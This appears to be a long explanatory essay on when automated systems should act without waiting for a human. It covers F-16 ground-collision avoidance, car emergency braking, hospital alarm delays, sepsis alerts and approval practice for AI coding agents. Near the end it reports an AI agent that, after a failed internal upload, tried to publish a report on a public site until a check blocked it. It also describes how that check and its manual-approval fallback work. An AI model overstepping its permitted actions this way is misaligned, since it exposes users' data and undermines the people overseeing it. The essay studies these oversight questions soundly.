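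If 600 F-16s each flew 200 hours a year, three needless activations per 1,000 hours would add up to 360 a year, compared with one or two saves. Three events are too few to establish a reliable rate, and a test squadron may push the system harder than others do. Still, pilots appear to have accepted a system that could activate needlessly far more often than it saves anybody, probably because these activations are brief and pilots can cancel them.

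Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots might trust the system too much. The converging marks show how much room is left, so a pilot could use them to fly closer to the ground than before. That would change the behaviour that the 1.5-second limit is based on.

### Slower aircraft need earlier help

The F-16's computer can wait so long before stepping in because the aircraft can climb sharply. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, examines how to bring the idea to small civilian aircraft. Certified autopilots in these aircraft generally pull less than 2 G, so a climb may not clear a mountain, and the computer also needs to evaluate left and right turns.

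LeClair and colleagues judged activations with 4 to 10 seconds available to be acceptable for an unaware, disoriented civilian pilot, based partly on limited flight tests in a 61.3-hour campaign. This gives a much weaker guarantee than the F-16 has that the system won't pre-empt the pilot. A civilian pilot with ten seconds left might well have recovered unaided, since regulators expect pilots to respond within about five seconds to an instruction from an airliner's collision-avoidance system.

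The proposed safety standard does not demand a perfect rescue. From the point at which the system takes over, it should fail to clear the ground less often than an average pilot would. LeClair and colleagues also use a *risk ratio* to include crashes that the system itself causes:

risk ratio = (crashes outside its scope + crashes it fails to prevent + crashes it causes) / crashes expected without it

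For example, suppose 100 crashes would happen without the system. With it, 15 happen in conditions it was not designed for, 4 happen despite its intervention, and it causes 1. The ratio is 20/100, or 0.20, which is an 80% reduction in crashes. A ratio above 1 would mean the system makes flying more dangerous.

The ratio counts every crash equally, but the proposed failure limits quantify "do no harm" by being stricter for dangers the system creates than for crashes it fails to prevent. The system may fail to clear terrain with a probability of up to one in 1,000 per flight hour. For a false activation that creates a risk of collision, the limit is one in 10,000 near airports and one in 100,000 en route. LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, whose crashes involved an automatic safety function, as a reason to test for harm as well as for successful rescues.

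### When a car should brake

Automatic emergency braking raises the same problem, except that a driver approaching a stationary car can usually either brake or swerve. A car with speed v and braking deceleration a must start braking at least v/(2a) seconds before it would otherwise hit the stationary car. If it has to move sideways by a distance y to avoid the collision, with sideways acceleration b, it must start swerving at least √(2y/b) seconds before, whatever its speed.

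The table assumes hard braking at 8 m/s², a 1.8-metre swerve at 6 m/s², and no brake delay. The last column shows what happens if the car brakes only when the driver can no longer avoid a collision by braking or swerving.

| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.52 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 0 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 1.04 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 30 km/h |
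| 100 km/h | 1.74 seconds | 0.77 seconds | 74 km/h |

A car with automatic braking can wait for the driver at low speed and still stop in time. At high speed, a driver can still swerve after it is too late to stop, so a car that waits until the driver can no longer swerve can only soften the crash. The designer has to choose between braking early, which interrupts some drivers who were about to steer around the obstacle, and braking late, which lets the car hit the obstacle at speed if the driver wasn't going to act. This problem rarely arises in an F-16 because its automatic recovery works almost as late as anything the pilot could do.

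UN Regulation 152, which covers emergency braking in cars and vans, requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking when the system can anticipate the collision in time. Otherwise the warning must come no later than the braking. Designers must also minimise warnings and avoid automatic braking where the driver would not recognise an impending collision. The regulation lets the driver interrupt the braking.

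A 0.8-second warning gives an attentive driver a chance to act but is too short for many distracted drivers. In Lee and colleagues' simulator, even drivers who got an early warning took more than 0.8 seconds on average just to release the accelerator. Automatic braking therefore has to provide most of the protection for a driver who is looking away.

Crash records support the same conclusion. In a 2017 analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Jessica Cicchino used police reports from 22 US states to compare vehicles that had optional crash-prevention systems with the same models without them. Vehicles with only a warning system had a 27% lower rate of running into the vehicle in front, and those with both a warning and automatic braking had a 50% lower rate. Unlike the counts of F-16 saves, this analysis had a comparison group, although people who pay for safety equipment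 may also drive more carefully. The difference between the two systems suggests that braking for the driver prevents many crashes that a warning would not.

### Asking the driver, then stopping

UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while the driver does something else. Because the driver is not expected to be watching, a warning at the last second would be useless. The car must alert the driver early to take over, and it must have a fallback action ready.

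When the car reaches the limits of what it can handle, it issues a takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand. The car must make the demand more insistent within four seconds. If the driver has not taken over after ten seconds, the car may begin a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, in which it switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The car may start this manoeuvre sooner after a severe failure. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or steer to avoid it without waiting for the driver.

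For a foreseeable event, such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the regulation requires the demand to come early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver never responds. The car therefore needs time to brake in addition to the ten seconds. At 60 km/h, the original speed limit for these systems, a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds and needs another 35 to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, which an amendment has allowed since January 2023, the two distances are 361 and 163 metres, so the demand must come more than half a kilometre before the event.

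This arrangement doesn't depend on predicting exactly how quickly the driver will respond. A driver who needs 12 seconds will find the car slowing down, which is annoying but much safer than being left in charge of a moving car after ten seconds. Stopping in a motorway lane is still less safe than a successful takeover, because other traffic may run into the car.

### An emergency landing with the pilots awake

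Garmin's Autoland can fly a small aircraft to an airport and land it if the pilot can't. A passenger can start it with a button, or it can start automatically. Its first complete use in an emergency came on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air with only two pilots on board lost cabin pressure over Colorado. Autoland engaged, selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, and landed the plane there.

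The aircraft's automated radio messages reported that the pilot was incapacitated. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, both pilots were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. They chose to leave the system engaged because of the difficult conditions, including mountains and icing.

The pilots did nothing because they consented, but the system treated their inaction as a sign of incapacity. The mistake did little harm because landing was the right action either way and the pilots could have disconnected the system. It would have mattered more if the system had interrupted something else they were trying to do. Autoland also began long before the last possible moment, because a pilot short of oxygen may soon be unable to judge whether help is needed.

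### What last-moment action requires

Auto GCAS depends on three conditions: the computer can calculate the deadline, the rescue nearly always works, and everybody agrees on the goal. In flight tests, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups over 103 flights without a failure, according to Airman Magazine. No pilot in ordinary flying wants to hit the ground, so the system doesn't have to work out what the pilot is trying to achieve.

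Office work often lacks a computable deadline. Suppose a system's estimate of the last safe moment has a normally distributed error, and the designer accepts a 1% chance of acting too late. The system must then act 2.3 standard deviations before the estimated deadline. An aircraft system with a standard deviation of 0.2 seconds would act about half a second early, leaving the pilot nearly all the available time. For an agent watching a failing web service, the standard deviation of its estimate of when the damage will become serious might be five minutes. It would have to act almost 12 minutes early, which might leave no time for a human to act first.

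The agent's intervention is also less reliable. Restoring the old version may not fix the problem if the fault lies elsewhere, and it may damage data that the new version has already changed. If the company wants to keep its new feature, a lower error rate is also not the only goal.

Medicine can lack all three. Doctors often can't calculate when a patient's condition will become irreversible, a treatment that rescues one patient may injure another, and patients may refuse treatment that would prolong their lives. Some medical emergencies are more like the F-16's situation. For example, an implanted defibrillator can detect a lethal heart rhythm and deliver a shock when the patient has no time to call for help.

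Where these conditions are missing, the approach in Regulation 157 is easier to copy than a last-second rescue. The agent could ask the engineer early and, if the engineer didn't answer, send customers to the backup server. It wouldn't have to find the last safe moment or know the right repair.

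## Hospital alarms and clinical alerts that are held back

Most hospital systems that detect a problem can only alert a nurse or doctor, who has to treat it. A bedside monitor sounds an alarm, for example, and a records system shows a message. These systems can therefore hold back only the alert, and hospitals have a strong reason to have them do so because staff get far more alarms than they can act on.

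One patient in acute care can set off as many as 350 alarms a day, or about one every four minutes. Between 85% and 99% of alarms need no immediate action, according to *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit*. Staff who hear many needless alarms respond more slowly or stop responding, which is known as *alarm fatigue*. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes Tanner's finding that nurses respond to about the share of alarms they believe are real, so nurses who think 10% are real respond to about 10%.

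Holding alarms back could therefore make nurses more likely to respond to the ones that still sound. If a ward has 20 alarms, two of them real, and a delay removes 12 of the false ones, the share of real alarms rises from 10% to 25%. By Tanner's rule, so does the chance that a nurse responds to a real alarm, though the delay also makes the two real alarms sound later.

### How an alarm delay works

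A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates what percentage of the hemoglobin in the blood is carrying oxygen. Staff set a lower limit, such as 90%. With an *alarm delay*, the monitor sounds only if the reading stays below the limit for a set time. Many monitors also average the last several seconds of readings, which adds a little more delay.

An alarm delay is a deferral window, and the monitor calls a nurse if the problem is still there when the window ends. Unlike in the web service example, the problem may clear without anyone acting, because the patient takes a deeper breath or a loose sensor settles.

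Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization for general care*, used 94,575 hours of readings from 3,430 patients on general wards to calculate the effect of different alarm settings. The table gives the projected number of low-oxygen alarms per patient per day.

| Alarm delay | Limit of 83% | Limit of 85% | Limit of 87% | Limit of 89% |
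|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1.9 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 28.8 |
| 30 seconds | 1.5 | 3.7 | 9.6 | 22.8 |
| 40 seconds | 1.1 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 17.5 |

At a limit of 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cuts the number of alarms from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day, because 44% of the low readings that had lasted 20 seconds ended within the next 20. The nurse would hear the remaining 2.7 alarms 20 seconds later. Lowering the limit by two points removes more alarms than doubling the delay, but it also prevents alarms for long spells of moderately low oxygen, which would still trigger an alarm after a delay.

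The right delay depends on what the monitor measures. Welch and colleagues chose delays of five seconds for a very fast or very slow heartbeat, 30 seconds for low oxygen and two minutes for abnormal breathing rates. At one hospital, 95% of the alarms for fast breathing would have ended within two minutes. Jämsä, Uutela and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*, estimated that delaying alarms by an extra ten seconds in Finnish operating rooms might remove up to 42% of low-oxygen alarms but only 11% of alarms for low blood pressure. The monitors took blood pressure as a single measurement, so there was no new reading a few seconds later to correct a bad one.

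With the settings that Welch and colleagues chose, the database gave a total of 10.3 alarms per patient per day, and a separate hospital with 36 patients had 10.6. The totals were close only because differences between alarm types cancelled out. The separate hospital had fewer than a third as many heart-rate alarms and four times as many blood-pressure alarms. Welch and colleagues all worked for the company that makes the monitor, and they did not check whether the suppressed alarms had needed action.

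### What ended the alarm

Masabo, Waswa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, recorded 565,413 alarms from 49 newborns in a Kenyan hospital. A typical baby's monitor sounded nine times an hour, so a nurse caring for four or five such babies would have heard around 40 alarms an hour. Although the monitors already had a 15-second delay, 87% of the alarms lasted 30 seconds or less. Masabo and colleagues recommend longer delays, reasoning that many of these alarms ended without anyone intervening.

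They assumed this and did not observe it. A typical monitor's log shows when an alarm started and ended, and whether somebody silenced it or changed a limit (Sowan, Reed and Staggers, 2016, *Role of Large Clinical Datasets From Physiologic Monitors*). It doesn't show whether a nurse turned up the oxygen or moved the baby.

The difference matters for any calculation that replays old readings with a new delay. For example, a baby's oxygen falls, the alarm sounds after ten seconds, a nurse gives more oxygen, and the reading recovers at 25 seconds. A replay with a 30-second delay counts this as a needless alarm avoided. But without the alarm, the nurse might not have come, and the oxygen would have stayed low. Because the replay assumes that every reading would have recovered at the same time without the alarm, it can count the alarms that a delay removes but cannot show any harm from waiting.

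Very short alarms are less ambiguous. Jämsä and colleagues argue that no drug or other treatment could bring a reading back to normal in under ten seconds. A nurse can reattach a sensor in that time, though, and 30 seconds is long enough for simple treatments to work.

McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit*, had three people observe a newborn unit at the Mayo Clinic for an hour, during which 179 low-priority oxygen alarms sounded. Of the 131 that stopped by themselves, 128 needed no action from staff. Staff silenced the other 48, half of which needed action. An hour in one unit is a small sample, but it supports the view that most alarms that stop by themselves are needless.

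Turning off an alarm limit is sometimes a better remedy for needless alarms than a longer delay. In the Kenyan unit, 44.5% of oxygen readings were above the upper limit of 96%, while under 6% were below the lower limit. Too much oxygen is a concern for babies receiving extra oxygen. For the others, the study's protocol recommended turning the upper limit off, but staff did not always do so. If the limit is left on, a baby breathing ordinary air with a reading of 99% may set off the alarm for hours, and no reasonable delay would prevent that.

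### Studies that measured patients' oxygen

Suppressing alarms can leave more patients with low oxygen for longer. *Influence of pulse oximeter lower alarm limit on the incidence of hypoxaemia* (Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman, 1997) reports a trial in a recovery room that randomly assigned 647 patients to an alarm limit of either 90% or 85% oxygen saturation. There were 395 alarms with the lower limit, compared with 1,007 with the higher one. But 20% of patients in the lower-limit group stayed at or below 90% for more than a minute, compared with 11% in the other group, and 6% stayed at or below 85% for that long, compared with 2%.

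In both groups, about a third of the alarms were false, so most of the alarms that the lower limit removed were for real drops in oxygen. Some of those drops apparently lasted longer because no alarm sounded. The trial did not measure lasting injury.

Rheineck-Leyssius and Kalkman also calculated that keeping the limit at 90% and adding a 15-second delay would have removed 60% of the alarms, about as many as the lower limit did. They preferred the delay, which is probably safer because a patient whose oxygen stays low still sets off the alarm 15 seconds later. But they never tried the delay on patients, so the trial measured only the harm from lowering the limit.

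The Mayo Clinic team changed the alarm delay in practice, along with the alarm limits and, for some periods, the sensor. Alarms that stopped on their own fell from 14 to 5 per patient per hour, and babies still spent 50% of their time in the target oxygen range. That measure is coarse because the other 50% could be shallow dips or dangerous ones.

It is also unclear how much the delay contributed. With the original sensor, alarms fell from 10 to 6 an hour when the team lengthened the delay for low readings from 10 to 20 seconds. With the new sensor, the rate was 8 an hour with either delay. Staff surveys were mixed on whether responses improved. The share of staff who said they had witnessed a slow response to an urgent situation because of alarm fatigue was 37% before the project and 34% afterwards, but this difference could easily be due to chance. The share who said parents had raised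 concerns about how promptly staff responded to alarms fell from 51% to 32%. This is some evidence that fewer alarms led to better responses, although it relies on what staff remembered rather than measured response times.

*Evaluation of two SpO2 alarm strategies during automated FiO2 control* (Warakomska, Bachman and Wilinska, 2019) reports a randomised trial in Warsaw that switched 21 newborns each day between a 30-second alarm delay and a 90-second delay with wider limits. The longer delay and wider limits cut oxygen alarms from 5.2 to 1.6 an hour, and babies spent no more time with dangerously low or high oxygen. Episodes of high oxygen lasting three minutes or more were rare, but 11 of the 14 occurred with the longer delay.

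Unlike most patients, these babies had a machine continuously adjusting their oxygen. Treatment had therefore already begun when the timer started, and the alarm meant only that the automatic adjustments had not been enough. A delay that is safe in these conditions could be dangerous where a nurse has to make every adjustment by hand.

Warakomska and colleagues offer a reason to keep delays to about a minute. They cite research by Poets and colleagues in which episodes of very low oxygen that lasted over a minute were linked to poor long-term outcomes, though only 14% of such episodes lasted that long. If harm accelerates after a minute, the stopping rule from the mathematical models supports sounding the alarm before then. However, the link is a correlation, and it may arise because sicker babies have longer episodes.

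### Alerts that come back

Electronic patient records also produce alerts, for example when a patient is due for a test or two drugs might interact. An *interruptive* alert appears over the clinician's work and requires a response. A *non-interruptive* alert stays in a corner of the record until somebody looks at it. Many interruptive alerts have a button that lets the clinician postpone them, and the system determines when they reappear.

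*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* (Chen, Cutrona and colleagues, 2023) followed two such alerts for a year in cancer clinics. One reminded staff to ask patients about smoking. The other prompted clinicians to discuss treatment with smokers and refer them to a clinic that helps people quit. Each had an interruptive and a non-interruptive form. If a clinician postponed the interruptive form, it came back after ten minutes or when someone reopened the patient's record.

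The screening alert appeared 2.7 times for every time staff completed it, and the treatment alert 2.1 times. In one clinic, the screening alert appeared almost 13 times per completion. Postponing an alert saved little or no time. Staff spent 52 seconds per visit postponing the screening alert and 53 seconds completing it, while the treatment alert took 67 seconds to postpone and 50 to complete. The postponement totals can include several postponements in one visit, and that repetition is part of the problem. An alert that returns after a fixed ten minutes, whatever the clinician's reason for postponing it, may interrupt the same conversation twice.

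A completed alert was also weak evidence that anyone had acted on it. Staff marked the screening as done in 55% of visits but recorded the patient's answers in only 32%. Clinicians responded to the treatment alert without postponing it in 87% of visits and referred the patient in 2%. Only 12% of visits involved a patient identified as ready to quit, which explains some of the gap between responses and referrals. Because there was no comparison group, it is unknown how many of the 22 referrals clinicians would have made without the alert.

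### Alerts that stand down

A better-timed alert would first check whether the clinician has already acted. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a good test case because it can kill within hours and doctors begin treatment with orders that appear in the patient's record. Clinicians who suspect sepsis usually order blood cultures, a test for lactate (which builds up when tissues lack oxygen), antibiotics and fluids.

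ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Sepsis Electronic Prompting for Timely Intervention and Care for Inpatients* describes a trial of 12,284 patients in four groups, in which an alert went to the nurse, the prescriber, both or neither. The trial excluded patients for whom the alert would have come too late to matter. The prescriber's alert counted as too late if an order for sepsis treatment already existed, but the nurse's did only if somebody had already collected the samples or completed the treatment. This distinction makes sense because a doctor's order doesn't show whether the nurse has carried it out. The trial has finished, but no results seem to have appeared yet.

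Leisman, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care*, tested a reminder for sepsis care that was due soon but not yet done. US guidelines set a three-hour limit for the first steps of this care. Once a clinician had confirmed that sepsis was likely, the system monitored the patient's record and prepared a page only if steps were still undone an hour before the deadline. Of 3,269 patients, 58% never needed a page. For the other 1,377, the hospital alternated weekly between sending the pages and withholding them.

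Clinicians ordered everything on time for 29.6% of patients when the system sent the page and for 21.1% when it withheld the page. Of the roughly 30 successes per 100 pages sent, about 21 would have happened without the reminder, so it added between eight and nine.

Among the 670 patients whose clinicians received a page, 198 had all their orders placed on time, but only 152 received all the care on time. An alert that stopped as soon as it found an order would have missed many patients whose care was ordered but not delivered on time.

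Mortality was about 8% with or without the page, although the trial was too small to detect a modest difference. Clinicians stopped the antibiotics within 48 hours in about a third of patients in both groups, so many of those patients may not have needed them. This is a reason to let a clinician decide on treatment even when the alert is well timed. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, argues that a predictive alert should prompt somebody to reassess the patient but should not start antibiotics automatically.

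### Models that follow the doctors

Leisman and colleagues' reminder concerned patients whom clinicians already suspected of having sepsis. Prediction models are meant to identify patients before anyone suspects sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model, which is built into one of the most common US record systems, gives each patient a risk score every 20 minutes. Its inputs include clinicians' actions, such as prescribing antibiotics.

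*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested how well the model performed before clinicians had acted, using 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

The table shows how the model's results changed as the researchers removed later predictions. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

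| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the clinician's first relevant order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before the first order, the model worked about as well as flagging patients at random would have, since 4.9% of all the patients developed sepsis. Most of its apparent accuracy came from patients whom a clinician was already testing or treating.

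Copying the clinicians explains only part of the Epic model's decline in accuracy. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but no orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria to 0.51 for those made before the first order. Early sepsis is hard to detect from any data, because the patient is less ill and the record contains less information. The Epic model's AUROC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if it relied on clinicians' orders.

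The cutoff may also be too strict. Clinicians order lactate tests and antibiotics for other reasons, so the first order may come before anyone suspects sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues counted only antibiotics and fluids as signs that clinicians had acted, the AUROC was 0.55, better than chance but still poor. Another limitation is that 228 patients with sepsis had no relevant order on record. An alert could matter most for patients like these, but we can learn little about them from an average over every case.

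Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had used the same model with different workflows and reported better patient outcomes. A model that ranks patients badly could still help if it prompts a useful check, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether it helps. But another evaluation, reported by EHRIntelligence, found that the model had limited potential to help clinicians act sooner. Raising the alert threshold reduced false alarms, but the model then missed more cases and detected sepsis later. Epic has since released a second version.

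Part of the difficulty is what developers train these models to predict. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model that predicted that moment four hours ahead would look impressive in a test but would still alert three hours after these clinicians would have started treatment. Clinicians on a busy ward may be slower than those reading a case description, so the real gap could be smaller.

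The same error could easily occur in software operations. If a developer trains an agent to detect failing services using past logs, and those logs include engineers' diagnostic commands, the agent may learn that a fault is likely whenever an engineer starts looking for one. It would score well on past incidents but be of little use to an engineer who has not noticed the problem.

### Trials of sepsis alerts

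*Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes one of the best-known results in the field, from a study of the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) that covered more than 590,000 patient encounters. Hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they did not. This difference doesn't measure what the alert adds, which would require comparing patients whose clinicians received it with similar patients whose clinicians didn't.

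Every patient in that comparison had an alert. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, points out that clinicians may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or a shift is better staffed, and that both affect survival. The study adjusted for some differences between patients, but the review still rated it at serious risk of bias. The result suggests that prompt treatment helps, but it doesn't show how much of the promptness was due to the alert. The US Food and Drug Administration has since cleared TREWS, and HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) presents it as detecting sepsis before clinicians suspect it.

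Randomised evidence is scarcer. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covers 11 studies, but only three looked beyond diagnostic accuracy to what happened when hospitals used the alerts. One was a randomised trial in Thailand, in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when clinicians had a machine-learning alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. The alert led to timely treatment for about eight more patients per 100, and as with Leisman and colleagues' reminder, most of the patients treated in time would have been treated in time without it.

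The largest trial used a much simpler alert. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the trial covered 60,000 adults on 45 hospital wards between 2019 and 2021. The alert went to the nurse and the doctor when a patient had at least two of three warning signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure, and confusion or drowsiness. None of these signs depends on a clinician's order, so the alert could not merely reflect what doctors already suspected.

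*Electronic sepsis screening among patients admitted to hospital wards* (Patient Safety Learning, 2024) reports that the trial, in five Saudi hospitals, found significantly lower in-hospital mortality over 90 days with the alert than without it. This is the strongest evidence here that a sepsis alert can save lives, but the hospitals also trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert, so the alert alone might achieve less. The wards switched to the alerts one group after another, in random order, so the researchers also had to separate the effect of the alerts from changes over time, including the pandemic.

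Before alerts were turned on in each ward, the system ran there silently, detecting the warning signs without showing staff anything. Critical Care Reviews calls these masked alerts. A silent period shows what clinicians do unaided for patients who would have triggered an alert. The agent watching the web service could run the same way for a month, recording when it would have restored the old version and leaving every fault to the engineers. Its log would then give the engineers' true response times, which cannot be measured when the agent acts first. During that month the agent would not prevent outages it otherwise could have, so a silent trial is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the agent helps.

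## Software assistants in daily use: their instructions and their records

The Electric Elves assistants, whose equations appear above, provide an early record of how deferral windows work in an office. Each researcher in the group had an assistant called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, ordered meals and volunteered its owner for presentations. The assistants ran around the clock for months. Scerri and colleagues first had them wait indefinitely for an answer, then for at most five minutes, but both rules failed.

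### How Electric Elves handled silence

When a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked its owner what they wanted and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two sets of branching rules, one to predict the owner's choice and the other to determine whether Friday should act or hand the decision over.

Once Friday had handed a decision to its owner, it waited for as long as the owner took to answer. In effect, it had no time limit and no fallback action. Colleagues were left waiting at the meeting room because the missing person's assistant had no answer to give them.

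The researchers then set the five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This worked better on the whole, but one time-out led Friday to wrongly cancel the weekly meeting, the mistake that prompted the formal model. Another led an assistant to volunteer its owner for a presentation that the owner didn't want to give. Friday's rules had assigned these decisions to the owner, and Friday was no better at making them after five minutes without a reply.

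A ten-minute limit would have expired less often, but Friday would still have made a poor guess each time it did. Changing the fallback was therefore more important than extending the limit. Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday should have postponed the meeting to give the owner more time.

Even a mild action can do harm if the agent keeps repeating it. One assistant delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, for a total of about four hours. It was applying a learned rule correctly, and any one of the delays might have been reasonable. But the rule did not account for the nuisance to everybody else, or for whether one long delay would have been better than dozens of short ones. An agent whose fallback is to ask again or wait a little longer needs a limit on repetitions and a different action to take when it reaches that limit.

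Some users wanted to keep certain decisions away from Friday regardless of its calculations. A later version let them forbid particular actions or require it to always hand them particular decisions.

### What developers tell current agents

Today's assistants run on language models, and some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic recognizes there that waiting for a person can seriously delay a long autonomous task. It wants Claude to look for ways to reduce the delay, for example by posing a question and working on something else in the meantime, or by making choices that are clear and easy to reverse. Anthropic thinks a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

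Under the constitution, Claude may raise concerns or decline a task, but it should not do something other than what the person requested unless explicitly asked. It should also respect people's right to make the decisions that are theirs. An agent following these rules could ask the engineer about the failing web service and read the logs while it waited. If restoring the old version might destroy data, it would need permission first.

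OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. Under the September 2025 version, an agent should work within a scope it has agreed with the user, including which side effects are acceptable and when to stop and check. The scope should also have a shutdown timer or an equivalent, after which work stops unless the user renews it. This is the opposite of Friday's timer, which gave the agent more authority when the user was silent.

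Neither company specifies how long the model should wait for an answer, leaving that to the model's judgment or to the software around it.

### When nobody answers an approval request

The software has to be more exact. In September 2026, a viewer of a live coding session about Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, asked what happens if the user never answers an approval request. *What Happens When Nobody Approves the Agent?* (El Bruno, 2026) describes a sample program written by the developer who answered.

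In the sample, an agent tries to buy ten shares in a simulated trade. It gives the user five seconds to approve and asks up to five times, so if the user never answers, the purchase is denied after 25 seconds. A "no" takes effect immediately and holds for the rest of that request, so the model can't keep asking until the user gives in. El Bruno sums up the principle as "Silence is not consent." The times are deliberately short for a demonstration, and a real product would need longer ones.

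Automatically denying an agent's request when no human answers in time suits a share purchase, because not buying leaves things as they were. But a failing web service gets worse while the agent does nothing, so the same rule lets the outage continue. Paging a second engineer would do less harm and still leave the decision to a human.

The earlier default in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, was to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention. Since August, new sessions on several plans have used an automated check instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Claude then looks for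 another route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The person is now the fallback for the machine, which reverses the usual order. Anthropic's announcement gives no time limit for the manual approvals, so a session that reaches that point may stop until somebody returns.

An agent's fallback can also be worse than its original plan. In one incident at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user to decide what to do next.

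### Approvals that people barely read

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests concern safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic also tested what happens when a command is dangerous.

A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one of each tester's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

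Testers caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check missed. If people had reviewed everything the check allowed, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, people would have to answer about 175,000 requests to stop one that the check had missed. At five seconds each, that would take more than 240 hours.

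The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where a mistake would not damage anything of their own. They might be more careful with their own code. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users were not randomly assigned to either mode, so differences in their work could explain some of that gap. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result.

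Users push back more on larger questions, rejecting 39% of Claude's plans compared with 3% of its requests for individual permissions. A plan gives users more to disagree with, and some rejections are surely matters of taste, but the contrast suggests that people think more carefully about a request when they have a view on its subject. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which would include restoring an old version of a live web service.

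### From approving to interrupting

Users can also let an agent work and stop it when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how Claude Code users did this in late 2025 and early 2026, before the automated check became the default. People with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.

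Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but a user who approves every step can refuse at the prompt and rarely needs to interrupt. The higher interruption rate may therefore reflect the same objections, made by interrupting instead of refusing. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably liked the tool more than those who gave up.

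Interrupting also requires somebody to be watching. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a mistake and stop it. By January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch closely for that long.

In about 32% of interruptions, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user had enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Usage records rarely show people wanting the next step for themselves, as these last two groups did. The count leaves out users who would have preferred to take that step but let Claude continue. CowCorpus, a set of recordings of people sharing web tasks with an agent, gives more detail about when people want to act themselves.

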